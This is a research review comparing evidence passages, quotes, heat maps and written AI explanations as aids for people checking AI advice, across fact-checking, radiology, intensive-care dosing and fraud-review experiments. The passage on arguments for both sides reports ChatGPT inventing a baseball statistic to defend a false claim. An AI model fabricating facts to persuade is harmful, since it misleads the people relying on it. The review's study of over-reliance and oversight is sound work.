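Suppose a loan officer asks a language model whether the bank's lending rules let her count an applicant's freelance earnings as income. The model can write a short justification for its answer, or the software can show her the relevant passages and let her draw her own conclusion. The justification is quicker to read but may be fluent and wrong. The passages take longer to read, but she can check the answer against them. Fok and Weld theorize that being able to check the answer is what makes an explanation useful. Researchers have compared the two formats mainly in fact-checking, where each claim has a known answer.

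### Passages compared with explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 80 online participants judged whether claims were true, for example that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to try to fool readers.

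Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims. The first group had no help. The second read the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system ranked as most relevant, nearly 1,900 words per claim. The third read a verdict and a short explanation that ChatGPT had based on those paragraphs. The fourth read ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, and the fifth had both the paragraphs and the explanation. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

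| Correct judgements | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall accuracy was 73% with retrieved passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanations, compared with 59% without help. Explanations were faster to use, taking participants 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 for passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they were probably not examining the wrong ones more closely.

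People who saw only passages, or arguments for both sides, did not see a single verdict from ChatGPT. This may partly explain why they did better on claims ChatGPT got wrong, as in the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues. The group with both passages and an explanation saw the verdict and took 2.7 minutes per claim. On claims ChatGPT got wrong, this group was right less often than the group with passages alone (43% vs. 54%), but with 16 people per group, that difference could be due to chance.

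Having ChatGPT argue both sides of a claim reduced over-reliance but made people reject more right answers. ChatGPT could usually produce a convincing case for a false claim, sometimes by inventing a fact. For example, it said Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager when defending that claim, but fifth, the correct rank, when arguing against it. In about a quarter of their comments on this format, participants said that both sides had ended up supporting the same answer, which made it easy to decide.

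### Which parts of the AI's output mislead people

A written explanation usually combines evidence, reasoning and a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated these parts in *Human-AI Complementarity* to study how people can oversee AI systems that outperform them. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, reasoned about each factual claim and gave a verdict. Online participants used it to check sentences written by Google's chatbot.

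The fact-checking software judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while participants working alone were right 75.1% of the time. Jain and colleagues ran the software 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed on the verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest (62% or less), the software was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

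Ten groups of about 72 people each then received different parts of the output. The table shows results for the 280 sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| Correct judgements | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

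Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also led to over-reliance, while a verdict alone did not clearly do so. Search results without selected quotes made no measurable difference, and neither did two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. Jain and colleagues suggest that participants may have ignored the opposing outputs because that display was twice as long as any other.

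There is strong evidence that verdicts with reasoning cause over-reliance (p < 0.001) and weaker evidence that quotes raise accuracy. The p-value for quotes, 0.023, was the lowest from nine comparisons with the unaided group and would not be significant after a standard correction for that many tests. Quotes were also not significantly better than most of the other displays.

The benefit of quotes also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided participants from the same pool judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, and quotes did not improve on that. The full output with a confidence score reduced accuracy to 70.0%. An officer who knows the lending rules well might gain little from selected passages and still be misled by a confident verdict.

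Some participants could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right, but they still over-relied on the AI's reasoning and verdict. A larger bonus did reduce over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, perhaps because a broken path is easier to spot than a flaw in written reasoning.

Jain and colleagues also tested dividing the work, with the AI deciding the cases it was confident about and people voting on the other 280. Combined accuracy was 91.3% when people had quotes to help them and 89.3% when they had no help, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But many of the people with quotes had practised in earlier rounds, and when practised people did both versions, combined accuracy was 90.5% with quotes and 90.3% without. Almost all the gain therefore came from dividing the work, and even that gain may not carry over to other tasks. *Toward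 Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgements added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's own accuracy, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) continues this work on oversight.

### Whether people open the evidence

The experiments described so far showed the evidence on the screen, but commercial assistants more often put it behind links. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

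| | Bare answer | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Minutes, when the AI was right | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Minutes, when the AI was wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

Sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, whereas explanations made them accept more of both. Participants clicked on a source in only about a quarter of the cases that offered one, and 189 of the 308 never did. When they clicked, they took 2.1 minutes, compared with 1.1 when they didn't, and rejected 37% of wrong answers, compared with 24%. People who choose to click may be more careful anyway, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. Even after clicking, participants gave the wrong answer most of the time when the AI was wrong,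 although the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate.

An explanation may also make people less curious. After a bare correct answer, 71% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, but only 28% did after an answer with an explanation.

Three of the twelve explanations written for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one on Brazil, for example, said "yes" and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is just under half. Participants resisted 30.3% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. This comparison depends on three questions, but Si and colleagues found something similar. In their study, self-contradiction made up about 41% of the reasons participants gave for correctly overruling an explanation. People may lose this clue as language models become more consistent.

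In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) made evidence much easier to reach. Their 208 online participants saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents that opened with a click in the same window. One group also read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. The third group got no explanation.

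Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three opened none. The share who did so for every claim was 83% without an explanation, 57% with a verdict explanation and 55% with an uncertainty explanation. Participants who trusted the system less reported using the evidence more.

Participants had to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. They used 73% of correct predictions and 36% of incorrect ones, with no significant difference between the three groups. Those who read uncertainty explanations used the fewest incorrect predictions (32%, compared with 39% for verdict explanations), but the difference could be due to chance, and some found the explanations confusing.

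The acceptance rate of 36% isn't comparable with the seemingly much worse rates in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, because people who chose more research didn't have to find the right answer. Every group could open the documents, so this experiment doesn't show how much the documents improved decisions. It does suggest that people will read evidence that is short and close at hand. In early trials they read it so closely that they ignored the AI, so Warren and colleagues changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. The experiment is also a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the thesis isn't independent evidence.

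### What checking costs

Three of these experiments show the same exchange. Compared with a written explanation, evidence leads to fewer correct decisions when the AI is right and more when it is wrong. If the loss on right answers is $l$ percentage points and the gain on wrong ones is $g$, evidence produces more correct decisions overall when the AI's accuracy is below

$$a^* = \frac{g}{g + l}$$

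For the passages and explanations that Si and colleagues compared, $g$ is 19 and $l$ is 8, so the break-even accuracy is about 70%. It is about 74% for the quotes and full output that Jain and colleagues tested, and about 75% for the sources and explanations that Kim and colleagues tested. The estimates are imprecise, so their close agreement is partly luck. People may also react differently to a system that makes mistakes less often. Still, Jain and colleagues found that some other displays did better than quotes when the AI was more confident, as this calculation predicts.

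The results from Si and colleagues imply that, when an AI system is right 78% of the time, showing people retrieved passages instead of written explanations prevents about 4 errors per 100 claims in which they side with a wrong verdict, but adds about 6 in which they reject a right one. Ignoring reading time, passages would still be preferable if following wrong advice did more than 1.5 times the harm of rejecting right advice. But they take about 150 minutes longer to read per 100 claims. Even if the AI were right only half the time, passages would prevent a net 5.5 errors per 100 claims, or one for about every 28 minutes of extra reading, which is worthwhile only for high-stakes decisions such as a mortgage.

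People do less work if they read evidence only when the AI is unsure. When Jain and colleagues tested this division of labour, people checked 15% of the sentences. The confidence threshold may work less well on new sentences, because the researchers chose it and measured its success on the same data. This approach also leaves the confident cases to the AI alone, which a bank or hospital might not allow. An alternative is to show a written explanation when the AI's confidence is moderate and quotes when it is low. Si and colleagues suggest something similar, but when Jain and colleagues tried combining formats in this way, accuracy was no higher than with a single format.

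### Incomplete and one-sided evidence

Readers can check an answer only against what the search found. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten retrieved passages contained every sentence needed to judge the claim in 81.5% of cases. ChatGPT was right about 80.4% of these claims, but only 67.6% of those with some evidence missing. Participants also did worse when evidence was missing, whichever kind of help they had. The explanation does not protect readers from this problem, because ChatGPT wrote it from the same passages.

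Readers may not notice when retrieved passages leave out relevant evidence. One participant, who had both the passages and a correct explanation, was shown the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. The participant found only a couple of tours in the articles but still judged the claim true. Participants with passages were more confident in their wrong judgements than those who had only an explanation.

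A genuine quotation can mislead when it is taken out of context. One of the claims Warren and colleagues used, that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, came from a quotation cut short. According to the full passage, this was true only of badly placed windmills, and one on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. A search result containing only the shortened quotation would support the false claim in the source's own words. Jain and colleagues had their software check that every quote was word for word, but such a check cannot show whether a quote is representative. Their favourable result for quotes may depend on the search having found useful material even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

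Readers also need to know where evidence comes from. Warren and colleagues withheld source names so that familiarity would not influence participants, and told them to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Many participants tried to guess the sources anyway, and some took statistics as a sign of quality. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, several participants found an answer more credible just because it came with links. Kim and colleagues warn that poor or invented sources could therefore increase over-reliance.

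### Tasks with no source to consult

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two tasks in which no document settles the answer. In the first, 27 participants had to find the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. After they also saw an explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, but their confidence rose.

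A second experiment with the same puzzles compared formats among 100 people, in groups of 20. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Participants who read a language model's explanation found the correct answer to 16.2% of the puzzles that the AI got wrong. Those who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer did so for 37.5%. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

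The second task used logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test, the LSAT. Here the written explanations worked far better. Eighty people, again in groups of 20, solved ten problems with an AI that was right on six:

| | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
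| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the people who read the language model's explanations did better than the AI's own 60%. They also corrected more of the AI's errors, whereas explanations that worked only by persuasion would have led them to correct fewer. This is probably because a logic problem contains everything needed to solve it, so readers can check each step of the argument against the text. Checking ChatGPT's explanation of a claim about Neptune would require looking up the facts. Participants still left more than half of the AI's wrong answers to the logic problems uncorrected.

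A loan officer faces both kinds of question. She can settle whether freelance earnings count as income by reading the bank's rules, if the search finds the right clause and its exceptions. But she can't look up whether the applicant will repay, and she can't deduce the reasons for a prediction from the file.

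## Controlled experiments with doctors and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far knew little about the task. A radiologist, by contrast, has read thousands of X-rays before she sees any AI advice, and a fraud analyst knows what purchases on a stolen card tend to look like. Professionals can compare the advice and its explanation with what they already know. This may make them better at spotting wrong advice and help them get more from an explanation, but it may also mean they don't need one. Researchers have studied this mainly with doctors and fixed explanations.

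### Marked regions and typical images

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of explaining AI advice on chest X-rays. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, an article by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), summarises the experiment. Of the 220 physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight X-rays, first opening the image and then seeing a simulated AI system's diagnosis, which they could accept, edit or reject. The diagnosis was right for six X-rays and wrong for two.

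One group saw a box around the region of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw the patient's X-ray beside a typical one of the suggested condition, with a note that the two were similar. Prinster and colleagues call the typical image a "global" explanation, but it is a prototype and doesn't describe the model as a whole.

| | Marked region | Typical image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
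| Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on the advice when the AI was right | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on the advice when the AI was wrong | 19.6 | 23.5 |

The difference for right advice was significant (p < 0.001), but the difference for wrong advice was not (p = 0.39). If these averages are taken at face value and all errors count equally, marked regions lead to more correct diagnoses whenever

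$$7.5a > 2.5(1 - a)$$

where $a$ is the share of cases in which the AI is right. This holds whenever the AI is right in more than a quarter of cases. In the experiment, physicians were right about 76% of the time with marked regions and 71% with typical images. They would have been right 75% of the time by accepting every diagnosis.

The estimate for wrong advice is imprecise because only about a quarter of the diagnoses involved it. If each diagnosis is treated as independent, the data are consistent with marked regions being anywhere from 11 points worse to 6 points better. Even if they were 11 points worse, marked regions would increase the number of correct diagnoses overall if the AI was right in more than about 59% of cases.

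When the AI's advice was right, two of the eight X-rays accounted for about half of the advantage of a marked region over a typical image. For a rib fracture, 64% of physicians were correct with a marked region and 46% with a typical image. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. On the other six X-rays combined, they were 97% and 93%. A marked region probably helps most when the abnormality is easy to overlook, since a typical image of a broken rib doesn't show which of the patient's ribs is broken.

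Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the typical images by hand, so software may produce less helpful versions of both. Every physician saw one format or the other, so the experiment shows which format did better, but not whether either was better than a diagnosis without an explanation.

### Quick agreement with the AI

Prinster and colleagues also measured "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. They scored how closely a physician's final diagnosis agreed with the advice, counting disagreement as negative, and divided that score by the time the physician spent considering the advice. A physician who fully accepts the advice after 10 seconds scores 100/10 = 10, and one who does so after 40 seconds scores 2.5. A physician who completely rejects it after 10 seconds scores −10.

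Scores were higher with marked regions, whether the advice was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues therefore warn that marked regions may increase over-reliance.

However, faster decisions may not mean that physicians checked the advice less. A physician who looks at a boxed rib and sees the fracture has checked the advice, and the box has made the check quicker. Under Fok and Weld's verification theory, a good explanation should do this. Quick agreement with wrong advice is more worrying, because a physician who checked properly should have disagreed. But when the advice was wrong, physicians made wrong diagnoses about equally often with either format, so the experiment provides clearer evidence that marked regions saved time than that they caused extra mistakes.

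### Accurate explanations of wrong advice

An explanation can be accurate even when the advice is wrong. Suppose an AI system diagnoses pneumonia and explains that the lower part of the left lung looks cloudy. The lung may look cloudy there because part of it has collapsed, not because of pneumonia. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) varied the correctness of the advice and of the explanation separately. They counted an explanation as correct if its clinical content was accurate, whether or not it was faithful.

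The 85 participants ranged from medical students to doctors training in radiology, mostly in the UK and Romania. Each judged 80 chest X-rays, for which the AI suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. For 20 of the images, participants saw only the suggestion. For the others, they also saw a heat map, a written explanation or both, with 20 images for each format. Three experienced radiologists had judged whether each finding was present and rated the accuracy of each explanation from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues then divided the explanations into a more accurate and a less accurate half, which gave four combinations:

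| Advice | Explanation | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | More accurate | Convincing | Correctly suggests pneumonia and describes it well |
| Right | Less accurate | Confusing | Correctly suggests aspiration (inhaled food or fluid) but explains it badly |
| Wrong | Less accurate | Revealing | Wrongly suggests a collapsed area of lung and explains it badly |
| Wrong | More accurate | Misleading | Wrongly suggests bleeding in the lung, with plausible evidence |

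Across all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats. But when the advice was wrong, participants were less accurate with written explanations than with heat maps (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both together (by 7.3 points). They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave a written explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other formats.

The differences depended on the combination:

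| Combination | Reported differences |
|---|---|
| Convincing and revealing, taken together | Accuracy with both formats was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 higher than with text alone and 4.5 higher than with heat maps alone |
| Confusing | Accuracy with text alone was 6.6 points higher than with heat maps and 5.7 higher than with both |
| Misleading | Participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI when they read text than when they saw no explanation |

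For the convincing and revealing combinations, the statistical model predicts an accuracy of 76.5% with text alone. The reported differences imply about 77% with no explanation, 79% with heat maps and 84% with text and heat maps together. When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the advice, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heat maps and by 3.9 points with both formats, although the 3.9-point drop was just short of significance (p = 0.06).

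These results suggest that text made people more willing to agree whatever its quality. That helped when a poor explanation accompanied correct advice but did harm when the advice was wrong. Adding a heat map may have given participants something to check the text against. For example, if the text describes a problem in the left lung and the heat map highlights the right lung, a doctor has a reason to look again. Adding the heat map to the text took almost no extra time. Participants spent 43.1 seconds per image with both formats, 42.8 with text alone, 39.6 with a heat map alone and 36.0 with no explanation. Using both formats on forty X-rays would take less than five minutes longer than using none.

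More accurate explanations therefore do not always lead to better decisions. If software described every X-ray perfectly but its diagnoses were no better, its advice would become more convincing whether or not it was right. Useful explanations are noticeably worse when the advice is wrong. This was partly true in the study, where the radiologists generally rated explanations of wrong advice lower. Kayser and colleagues chose the images so that every level of explanation quality was well represented, which may have made misleading and confusing explanations more common than in ordinary use.

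Participants did not prefer the formats that helped them reject wrong advice. They ranked text highest on average and heat maps lowest, and they thought the AI with heat maps was about 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same model made all the predictions.

After correction for the number of tests, several of the differences were no longer significant, but the benefit of using both formats when explanation and advice matched in quality remained significant. The radiologists who set the standard agreed with each other only moderately, so some of the "wrong" advice may have been debatable. The model that wrote the explanations was trained on sentences from hospital radiology reports. Current general-purpose language models can write longer and more fluent explanations, and we can't tell from this experiment how strongly those would persuade doctors.

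### Heat maps that expose a biased model

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice that a model is biased. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They worked in hospitals in 13 US states and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Half saw only the AI's assessment, and the other half also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray.

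Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without a heat map and by 4.4 points with one. The researchers also deliberately trained biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps that highlighted irrelevant areas did not help clinicians recover.

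When the model was biased by age, the heat map highlighted areas of low bone density. To recognise the bias, a clinician would have to realise that the model was using thin bones as a sign of old age, and old age as a reason to diagnose pneumonia. The heat map shows only that the model used thin bones. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model.

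Even doctors who recognised the bias could not have told from that alone whether the patient had pneumonia, since an 85-year-old may well have it. Fok and Weld's objection to explanations that only describe the model's reasoning applies here too.

If such a system raises accuracy by 4.4 points on ordinary cases and lowers it by 11.3 points on biased ones, as these results suggest, it lowers accuracy overall once the bias affects more than about 28% of cases. A hospital can estimate that share by testing the model on patients of different ages, which is probably a more reliable safeguard than expecting each doctor to notice a pattern in the heat maps.

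With unbiased models, heat maps usually add little to the advice. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the gain from the heat map was not significant. Haag's meta-analysis found a similarly small average benefit. The review rated only eight (15.7%) of the studies it assessed as having a low risk of bias. The most rigorous of these compared counterfactuals with two kinds of attribution, but its 118 participants were not experts. Another surveyed 97 clinicians about heat maps without testing their decisions.

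### Drug doses with no known correct answer

In X-ray experiments, researchers can count correct diagnoses, but doctors often make decisions for which nobody knows the best answer. For example, they treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the ideal doses for a given patient are unknown.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured how much advice changed the doses doctors chose. On a computer, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients. For some patients, they had no advice. For others, they saw what other doctors had prescribed, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the factors that had influenced it most.

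AI recommendations shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml with one, compared with doses chosen without advice. Vasopressor doses shifted equally in both conditions. The doctors took about 80 seconds per case whether or not they saw an explanation. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice.

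The explanations therefore didn't make the advice more persuasive, unlike the written explanations that Kayser and colleagues tested. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the advice alone may already have had as much influence as it could, or that a simple list of factors was not very convincing. Some doctors said the listed factors made little physiological sense. A system trained on thousands of patients may find patterns that doctors don't know about, but explanations based on those patterns are less likely to convince them.

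Average shifts can also hide an improvement, because if people follow good recommendations more and bad ones less, the two changes could cancel out. To detect such an improvement, an experiment needs to include some clearly bad recommendations.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) included clearly bad recommendations and used a more realistic setting. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians examined a mannequin in a simulated ward, with a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. They prescribed doses for six patients, then saw AI recommendations on a screen and prescribed again. Four recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, with extremely high or low doses. The screen always showed four explanations: the most important factors, the three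 most influential training cases, the predicted effect on the risk of death, and how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives.

The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if the system were about to administer them automatically. The abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases in which physicians asked for a second opinion. The 29% does not include such cases, so 83% is the fairer comparison.

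Even this result doesn't show that the explanations helped, because every physician saw them. Eye-tracking data suggest the explanations contributed little. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, recorded where 19 of these physicians looked. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations, or pauses of the gaze, in unsafe cases and 704 in safe ones. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones. This difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real increase.

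Festor and colleagues add that the physicians did not look more at the monitor or the chart after seeing unsafe advice. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they could probably recognise an extreme recommendation by comparing it with their own. If so, deciding first helped them, though the experiment had no group that saw the AI's advice from the start.

The physicians' opinions of the explanations again did not match their behaviour. They rated the training cases least useful, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general. Yet relative to their size on the screen, the training cases drew more attention than any other explanation, possibly because doctors needed longer to work out why an earlier patient was relevant. All four formats were on the screen together, so the experiment can't show how physicians would have used one on its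 own.

Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2022), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, compared separate explanation formats for another prescribing decision. They gave explanations to 41 medical practitioners who often used clinical decision support, then interviewed them. Practitioners confirmed or rejected prescriptions after seeing right or wrong AI advice, according to Lu's catalogue entry on the experiment, *Clinical decision support*. The advice came with no explanation, an explanation of the single case, examples, a counterfactual or a description of the whole model.

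Practitioners found two of the four formats easier to understand. Whether they thought an explanation helped them calibrate their trust depended partly on how well the display suited their work. The highlights of *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* list over-reliance as a risk of explanations in general. Lu classifies the trust measure as self-reported, so the experiment is weaker evidence about which format improves decisions.

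### Fraud analysts and meaningless explanations

Explanations may be most useful when the AI is unsure. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested them on such cases, using real transactions from an online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves transactions with a low risk score and rejects those with a high one. Analysts review most of the transactions in between, and about 15% of those used in the experiment were fraudulent.

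Three professional analysts each reviewed a share of 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. They could approve a transaction, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague. In five conditions, they saw the risk score and six features that had supposedly influenced it. Three of these conditions used real explanations, produced by LIME, a version of SHAP for decision trees, and a similar method called TreeInterpreter. The other two used fake explanations, with features picked at random or features that could not matter, such as the seconds in the transaction's time stamp.

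Instead of counting all errors equally, Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated what each one would cost the retailer. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs about three times its value, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and risks attracting more fraud. Rejecting a legitimate one costs about 0.8 times its value, because the customer may pay another way or may not come back. The share of revenue lost is then

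$$\frac{3 \times \text{value of approved fraud} + 0.8 \times \text{value of rejected legitimate purchases}}{4 \times \text{value of all legitimate purchases}}$$

The 4 covers the purchase itself and an estimate of the customer's future spending, at three times the purchase's value.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Fraud caught | Passed to a senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5% | 79 s | 48.6% | 5.9% |
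| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 s | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The risk score made the analysts faster without significantly changing the revenue lost. Average times include an added 600 seconds for every transaction passed to a senior colleague, so about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from passing on fewer transactions. Adding real explanations made the analysts slower again without improving their decisions, and the real explanations did no better than fake ones.

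Analysts caught less fraud with every type of explanation than with the score alone. These differences were not significant, but each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent transactions, too few to rule out either substantial harm or a modest benefit.

With fake explanations, the analysts rated the information as much worse and felt less confident than with real ones, but they didn't pass more transactions to a senior colleague. With real explanations, they were more confident than with the score alone, but their decisions were no better. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model relied on the same signs of fraud as the analysts, so the explanations gave them no new information.

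An earlier experiment with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), produced results more favourable to explanations. Unlike the later study, it raised the share of fraud in its sample to 50% and measured accuracy without considering the cost of errors. Amarasinghe and colleagues report that the score made analysts much less accurate in that experiment, and that explanations recovered much of the loss. They think the artificial fraud rate may have contributed, because analysts who expect mostly legitimate transactions may do badly when half are fraudulent.

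With only three analysts, neither experiment shows how others would respond. The conditions also came in a fixed order, so practice could have affected the results. But practice normally makes people faster, so it is unlikely to explain why the analysts slowed down when explanations first appeared.

### What expertise changes

Professional knowledge doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice. In the X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues, physicians reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time when the AI was wrong. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong advice about a skin condition. Intensive-care physicians did much better, stopping 83% of unsafe recommendations. This may be because an extreme dose falls outside the range a doctor would consider, whereas a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia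 is often a reasonable interpretation of the X-ray.

Specialists and non-specialists may also benefit from explanations in different situations. In a chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, discussed in the 2023 prescribing study, explanations improved accuracy among non-specialists but not specialists. Prinster and colleagues found that when the AI's advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxed regions than with typical images only if the AI stated high confidence, and radiologists only if it stated low confidence. Prinster and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists found confident, precise boxes especially persuasive, while radiologists were especially sceptical of typical images when confidence was low.

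That interpretation is uncertain because the AI's explanations changed with its stated confidence. At high confidence, the boxes were more precise and the typical images were closer to textbook cases. The physicians may have responded to the percentage, the visual explanation or both. The radiologists' advantage was clearer in their usefulness ratings. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated right advice 1.2 points higher than wrong advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.4 points higher.

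Years of experience had little effect on whether intensive care doctors followed the AI. In the prescribing experiment, experience explained less than 1% of the variation in how closely they followed it. In the simulated ward, physicians with less than five years in intensive care stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and senior physicians stopped 83%, a difference that was not significant. But the juniors asked for a second opinion far more often (70% compared with 28%). When those requests are counted, the juniors stopped or referred 94% of unsafe recommendations and the seniors 91%. An experiment that allowed doctors only to accept or reject recommendations would not have recorded this safeguard.

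Most of the radiologists and other physicians in Prinster and colleagues' experiment were still in training, and Kayser and colleagues deliberately recruited people who were not specialist radiologists. These results therefore apply more to doctors with a few years of practice than to senior specialists, who may need explanations less and be more confident in overruling them.

### What simulated cases cannot show

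As in the experiments with lay participants, the AI in these studies is usually wrong more often than a hospital would accept, which affects how useful a doctor's caution appears. In the simulated ward, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If physicians behaved the same way with a system whose recommendations were unsafe only 5% of the time, then out of every 100 recommendations they would stop about 4 unsafe ones and 28 safe ones. They would probably adapt by stopping fewer of both, but the experiment doesn't show how many unsafe ones they would then miss.

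Some experiments tested only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is one of them, so the improvement in accuracy it reports could come from participants being more willing to agree with the AI.

Simulations also leave out much of what doctors use to catch mistakes. In a hospital, an intensive-care doctor can discuss the advice with colleagues, or give some fluid, see how the patient responds and change the dose an hour later. Doctors reading a written case can do neither, and even a simulated ward shows each patient at a single moment. These experiments may underestimate how many errors doctors would correct over a day.

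These experiments may also overestimate how much attention doctors would pay to explanations. Kayser and colleagues asked participants to rate the explanation for every image, partly to make them engage with it, doubled the payment for the top 20%, and enforced breaks between formats. In the simulated ward, physicians had no time limit. Doctors have much less reason to read an explanation near the end of a shift, when patients are waiting and the system has been right all week.

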